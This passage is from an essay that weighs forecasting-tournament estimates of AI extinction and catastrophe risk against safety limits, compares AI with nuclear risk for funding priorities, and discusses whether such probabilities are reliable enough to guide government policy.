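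AI could also kill people in a catastrophe that humanity survives. The superforecasters' medians imply a 1.75% chance of such a catastrophe. If it typically killed more than about 23% of humanity, the superforecasters' figures would also put an average person's total risk of death from AI above the limit.

More basically, the 1 in 10,000 limit is for risks to an individual and takes no account of how many people would die together. The Executive has a separate guideline for major industrial accidents, which treats the death of 50 or more people in one accident as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. If we made that limit stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 800 billion a year for eight billion people, and both XPT estimates would exceed it many millions of times over. The individual limit happens to fall between the two estimates, but I don't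 think it's a good reason to treat a 0.38% chance of extinction as tolerable.

### AI compared with nuclear war

A donor or government department with a fixed budget for preventing disasters has to decide which danger comes first. In 2022, superforecasters ranked AI and nuclear risk differently for catastrophe and for extinction. They gave nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance and AI catastrophe 2.13%, but they thought AI extinction was about five times as likely as nuclear extinction (0.38% compared with 0.074%).

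To combine these forecasts, we need to know how many people would die in a catastrophe that left survivors. If it killed 10% of humanity, the minimum to count as a catastrophe, the superforecasters' medians would imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear war. If it killed more than 14%, the expected deaths from nuclear war would be higher. A superforecaster who cares only about people alive today could therefore reasonably put either danger first, but one who cares mainly about preserving future generations should put AI first, because extinction would prevent any from being born.

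For extinction, the gap between the groups hardly affects this ranking. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction was 5.1 times their median for nuclear extinction, and the experts' was 5.5 times, although different specialists supplied the experts' two medians. The ratios are close because the experts' estimates are much higher for both dangers, by similar factors.

The XPT organisers asked about priorities directly, both before and after the tournament. Participants answered three questions:

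- how they would divide an additional $10,000 among efforts to avoid different existential risks;
- how they would divide the time of 100 new researchers who could work effectively in many fields;
- how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were currently spending anything on avoiding catastrophes.

Both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Both groups gave AI a smaller share of the $50 billion than of the extra money or the new researchers.

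The organisers suggest that participants thought AI was underfunded at the time. Suppose the benefit of the next dollar is proportional to a danger's probability and inversely proportional to the amount already spent on it. With catastrophe risks of 2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear war, and hypothetical current spending of $200 million and $1 billion, the next dollar does 2.7 times as much good spent on AI as on nuclear war. But if spending starts from zero, the best division gives 65% of the money to nuclear war and 35% to AI. The same superforecaster could therefore favour AI on the first question and nuclear war on the third without changing any forecast.

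This agreement doesn't extend to how much society should spend in total. Participants had to divide the $10,000 among the dangers and couldn't return any of it to taxpayers. Making all their probabilities eight times smaller wouldn't have changed the best way to split the money. A government setting a total budget has to weigh spending on those dangers against spending on hospitals and schools, so an eightfold difference in the probabilities matters.

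Agreement on extra money is even weaker evidence of agreement on restrictions. A superforecaster might give AI most of the $10,000 because a few more researchers cost little and could help. A ban on large training runs might have a break-even probability of 1% or more once we count the medical and economic progress it would delay. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% can consistently support funding the researchers and oppose the ban.

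### Whether the estimates are good enough to use

All these comparisons treat the forecasts as reliable enough to measure against a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use them this way. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts in private decisions. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to explain why, and that it can't do this with a probability that lacks a sound basis.

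A forecaster could justify a probability by counting similar events, as car insurers do, but Narayanan and Kapoor say no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. They think we can't infer from the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster could also calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed to the frequency of large ones. We have no comparable theory of technological progress and government. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their judgements vary enormously.

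Their main example is the XPT, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to distinguish from it on the published chart. Even if we knew the AI experts were the right people to ask, a break-even probability of 1.9% would split their estimates almost as sharply as it separates the two medians.

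A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, because nobody can measure skill at forecasting very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. These numbers are so large partly because the two are judged on different sets of events, so luck in which events each gets outweighs the difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, I calculate that roughly 100,000 would be enough, of which about 1,000 would have true probabilities below 1%. That is still far more than any long-range tournament could offer.

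They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but it doesn't tell us how much to lower the estimates, and the superforecasters' low median shows that a forecasting community with such worries can still give low estimates.

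In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. She worked at Metaculus at the time and had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say restrictions on AI development would increase existential risk, and asks by how much. She also asks what range of risk estimates the policies they favour are meant to suit.

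I think policy can't leave probabilities out altogether. A government that rejects a delay with a break-even probability of 1.1% is acting as if the risk is lower than that, and one that accepts it is acting as if the risk is higher, even if it refuses to estimate the risk. Uncertainty about the estimate is no more a reason to reject the delay than to accept it.

Mistakes are also easier to find in explicit numbers than in words such as "negligible" and "more concerned", as one of Hickman's examples shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if AI enabled a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000.

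Her evidence that forecasts can be useful is less convincing for extinction risk. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. Forecasters could follow troop movements and revise their estimates each week, and everyone soon learned the outcome. The Ukraine example doesn't help much in choosing between 0.38% and 3% for an event that may be decades away.

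Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest for decisions whose break-even probability is within the range of serious estimates. If a delay makes sense at 2% but not at 1%, a government can't use the XPT to determine which figure is closer to the truth. If a measure breaks even at 20%, or at 0.01%, the forecasts don't need to be nearly as reliable. At least a tenth of superforecasters put the risk below 1 in 5 million and so would reject even a measure that breaks even at 0.01%, but a government would need a good reason to base its decision on their forecasts alone.

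### Policies that work on either estimate

A measure with other benefits can avoid much of the dispute. Its break-even probability is

(cost − other benefits) ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss from extinction).

A $1 billion programme that protects AI systems from theft and sabotage, and so removes 1 part in 10,000 of the extinction risk, would break even at a 3.6% chance of AI extinction if the loss is again valued at $275 trillion. Both XPT estimates are lower than that, so neither justifies the programme. If it also prevents $900 million of ordinary cybercrime, the break-even chance falls to 0.36%, which both estimates exceed. If it prevents more than $1 billion of cybercrime, it is worth funding even if the chance of AI extinction is zero. The cybercrime savings are also much easier to check than the effect on extinction risk.

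A government can do a good deal this way, but it can't avoid the disagreement entirely. If it adopts only measures that are worthwhile at 0.38%, it rejects those that are worthwhile at 3% but not at 0.38%, just as it would if it believed the superforecasters. These may be the measures that would reduce the risk most. People can also disagree about whether a measure raises or lowers the risk. If restricting AI makes extinction more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a higher estimate of the risk is a stronger reason not to restrict it.

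Another possibility is to agree in advance on restrictions that take effect only if tests find dangerous abilities. These would impose little burden before then, but the groups might still disagree after such a finding. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would have risen to only 1% if evaluators found such abilities. This is below the 1.9% limit in Jones's model with a risk aversion of 3, so the median sceptic could still consistently oppose a halt.
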